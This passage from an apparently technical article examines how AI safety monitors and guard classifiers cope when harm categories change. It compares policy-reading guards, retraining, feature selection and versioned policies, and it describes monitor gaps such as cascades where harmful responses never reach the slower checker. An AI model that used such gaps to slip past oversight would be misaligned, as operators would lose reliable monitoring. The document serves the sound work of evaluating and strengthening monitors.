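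Going from 8 categories to 9 in the example would add about 480 false alarms per 100,000 safe responses. If the ninth harm appears in ten responses per 100,000, even perfect detection would catch only ten. That many false alarms might be acceptable for catching instructions on making a weapon, but not for catching fake reviews. An operator could give the new category a stricter threshold, or have its alarms trigger a second check without stopping the response.

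### Guards that read a written policy

Most guards learn a policy during training. A policy-reading guard instead receives the policy as text with each item it judges, so the operator can add a rule by editing that text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this kind, which reason about the policy before giving a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the organisation ROOST, calls the approach "bring-your-own-policy" and advises developers on the wording and length of a policy.

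In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them:

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model before the extra training | 32.5% |

These figures understate how accurately the model judges individual policies. If a text came with ten policies and the model judged each one independently, an accuracy of 92.6% per policy would produce a score of 46.3%. With five policies, an accuracy of 85.7% would produce the same score. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each text had, so the figures can't be compared with ordinary accuracy, but they show that the extra training helped considerably.

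OpenAI also doesn't state whether the models had seen the test policies in training. The experiment therefore shows that they can apply several supplied policies, but not how well they would apply an unfamiliar one. On public data, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard, under its lenient reading, scored 81.3 and 82.8 on sets with the same names, so supplying a policy gave no clear advantage on familiar harms.

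Several papers from 2026 propose better tests of adaptation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a guard under one policy and tests it under others, using five policies that divide harms differently. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), also about images, separates policy families used in training from held-out policies. Its test includes pairs that present the same image under two policies with opposite correct answers, and a guard gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

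The same design would work for text. An evaluator could present the answer about the blood pressure tablets once with a policy that forbids medical advice without a referral and once with a policy that allows it. A guard that always answered "unsafe" would get half of the individual judgments right, but it would not get both judgments right in any pair. Scoring by pairs is therefore a much better test of whether a guard follows its instructions.

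*SafePyramid* (2026) requires text guards to identify every rule that a conversation violates. It treats adapting to an entirely new policy framework as a separate skill, because a guard may fall back on what it learned about safety in training. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that lets an operator narrow, widen or add rules while the system is in use. Being able to add a rule does not show that the guard will apply it accurately, which needs to be tested with rules held out of its training.

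Policy-reading guards are also slow, since they reason before they classify. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computation to check everything on a platform. For its own Safety Reasoner, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what the model checks, and sometimes runs the model in the background so that the user gets the response before the check finishes.

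As in the Gemini cascade, the slower reasoning model can't catch harmful responses it never receives. If the fast classifier flags only 20% of responses containing a new harm, even a perfectly worded new rule won't help the reasoning model catch the rest. The operator could also send the reasoning model a random sample of unflagged responses. But if 80 of 100,000 responses contain the new harm and get past the fast classifier, a 1% sample would include only about one of them. Sampling could reveal a new problem over time and would supply examples for improving the fast classifier, but it wouldn't protect many users.

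### Retraining, new features and fresh questions

The usual remedy is to collect examples of the new harm and retrain the monitor. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. That is a good reason to retrain for a serious and lasting harm, but so many examples are rarely available for a new one. In the Chinese political test, the guard whose developers had planned for the category also did better, though the test compared different guards rather than one guard before and after retraining.

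*NExT-Guard* points out that a new policy forces developers of supervised monitors to annotate data and retrain, and claims that its monitor allows "instantaneous adaptation" because the operator can select different internal features. The evidence for this claim is indirect. The paper tested single features as detectors for violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning, all familiar harms, and found that features with high selection scores tended to detect them well. The experiments did not hold out any category from feature selection and add it later.

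Selecting features for a new harm would still require labelled examples of it, and the autoencoder would need a feature that separates them from safe text. When the PGuard team ran the method on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the method's average F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.74 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. The team used its own calibration, so choosing features specifically for these subjects might have helped, though nobody has shown by how much.

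A different approach is to update the test questions. *SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) generates new safety questions in Chinese. It retrieves recent news events to include in the questions and uses a fine-tuned model and attack templates to make them less blunt. Language models declined these questions much less often than those in other benchmarks, while the share of successful attacks stayed about the same.

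SafetyQuizzer tests language models, so using it to evaluate monitors would require collecting the models' answers and labeling them under the current policy. The lower refusal rate would help, because a set of mostly refusals gives a monitor little to detect. But a question about this week's election fraud may still belong to an old category. Questions about recent events can show whether a monitor depends on outdated names and details, but only a revised policy adds a new kind of harm.

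The evidence for each remedy is thinner than the descriptions suggest:

| Remedy | Evidence of adaptation to a new category |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Indirect: a guard with a political category did far better on it than guards without one |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Tested with supplied policies, which may or may not have been new to it |
| Policy-adaptive image guards | Test designs with held-out policies, for images only |
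| *NExT-Guard*'s feature selection | Claimed, without a held-out category |
| SafetyQuizzer's questions | New events in tests of language models, without monitors |

An evaluator could compare monitors fairly easily by removing one category from all training and calibration data, measuring each monitor on it, and then supplying 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples. Monitors that learn from examples would use them to retrain or select features, while the policy-reading guard would receive a written rule from the start. At each step, the evaluator would measure detection rates for the new and old harms separately, along with the combined false alarm rate. Even a small test sample would be enough to reveal a large failure. If a monitor catches 6 of 30 examples, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, but it is almost certainly far below 90%.

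### A legal change with a known date

Some changes to harm categories take effect on a fixed date. For example, the European Union's new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An operator can prepare for such a change by comparing the wording of the law with its current categories. The MLCommons list already has a category for child sexual exploitation, so the operator would mainly need to check what that category covers. For images of adults, the definition of sex-related crimes mentions distributing intimate media without consent but not creating it. A monitor trained on this definition might flag a plan to share such an image but allow instructions for generating one.

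A text monitor can assess those instructions but not the picture, so a service that generates images would also need an image monitor. The operator's lawyers would need to determine whether the ban covers the written instructions, but the operator may want to block them either way. With test responses written before December, the operator could measure the monitor under both the old and new rules before the new ones apply.

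### When the output is an action

Most of these categories describe things a model might write. MLCommons' definitions cover "responses that enable, encourage, or provide instructions" for a crime, and Qwen3Guard's cover content. An agent can do damage without producing any such text. For example, an assistant with access to a company's files might issue a command to delete the folder "2019". The command contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful. It is harmless if the user asked for it and a backup exists, but it may be a disaster if the agent confused two folders.

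To judge the action, a monitor needs information about what the user authorised, which tool the agent is about to use and whether anyone could undo the result. A label on the command alone can't capture this. The policy must also specify when the check takes place, because an alarm after the deletion is too late, however quickly it comes. For this reason, *UniGuard* includes AgentDoG among the guards it compares. AgentDoG checks an agent's whole sequence of steps for risks that arise from tools, feedback from the environment and the combination of several actions.

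If operators extend an existing list of categories to cover actions, separate rules for deleting data, spending money and sending private information would be easier to test than a single "harmful actions" category, which would be too broad to label consistently. Each rule would need paired cases in which the action is identical and only the permission differs, much like the pairs with two policies.

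### Keeping versions of a policy

A score has a clear meaning only if readers know which policy produced the labels. An operator or benchmark builder could keep track of this as follows:

1. **Give every policy a version number and a start date.** Store the full text, including examples on both sides of each boundary. With every label, record the policy version, the category, the onset of harm and who or what assigned the label.
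2. **Describe the change before relabelling anything.** If the new rule is narrower, annotators only need to review responses that were unsafe under the old one. If it is wider, some of the old safe responses may now be unsafe, and annotators have to look for them.
3. **Search the old safe responses in two ways.** A policy-reading guard can pick out likely cases for people to check. People should also check a random sample of what it passed over. If they find no unsafe responses among 299, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the remainder are unsafe.
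4. **Keep the old labels.** Score the same monitor, with the same threshold, under both versions. In the example of the 1,000 responses, this would show that detection fell from 80% to 71% because of the labels alone.
5. **Recalibrate, then measure again.** Responses that have become unsafe no longer belong among the safe ones that set the threshold. Removing them may allow a lower threshold with the same limit on false alarms.
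6. **Keep one part of the test fixed and refresh another.** The fixed part shows whether the monitor changed, and the refreshed part shows how it copes with recent material. Combining them in one average would hide both results.

Onsets need rechecking even where the overall label stays the same, because a new rule can move the onset by several sentences, as in the cinema example.

The results should include the detection rate and number of examples for each category, including "Others", because an average can hide large differences between categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which is separate from the guard model PolyGuard, tested guards on a dataset built from official safety policies. The standard deviation of their F1 scores across categories was generally above 10 points. Under attack, the guards were also more robust on practices that regulations ban outright than on less strictly regulated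 ones such as insurance bias and market manipulation.

Reports should define each harm category alongside its score. In the PGuard team's tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 0.951 on the biology prompts in SOSBench and 0.085 on those in WMDP. Reporting either figure as the guard's performance on "biological risk" would mislead an operator whose policy defines that risk as the other dataset does.

Averages over categories also depend on how the categories are weighted. ALLaM, another of the Arabic models, gave unsafe or controversial answers to 4.4% of all prompts, as judged by Qwen3Guard. The figure is about 6.8% when the eleven named categories are weighted equally. An operator can instead weight each category by how often that harm occurs in its own traffic, and update the weights when the mix changes. Rare but severe harms would then barely affect the average, so they need separate minimum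 detection rates.

Evaluators can break down false alarms by which category's alarm went off, since a safe response doesn't belong to any harm category. A response that sets off several alarms should count only once in the total. If a new category causes most of the false alarms, the operator can raise its threshold without weakening the monitor for other harms.
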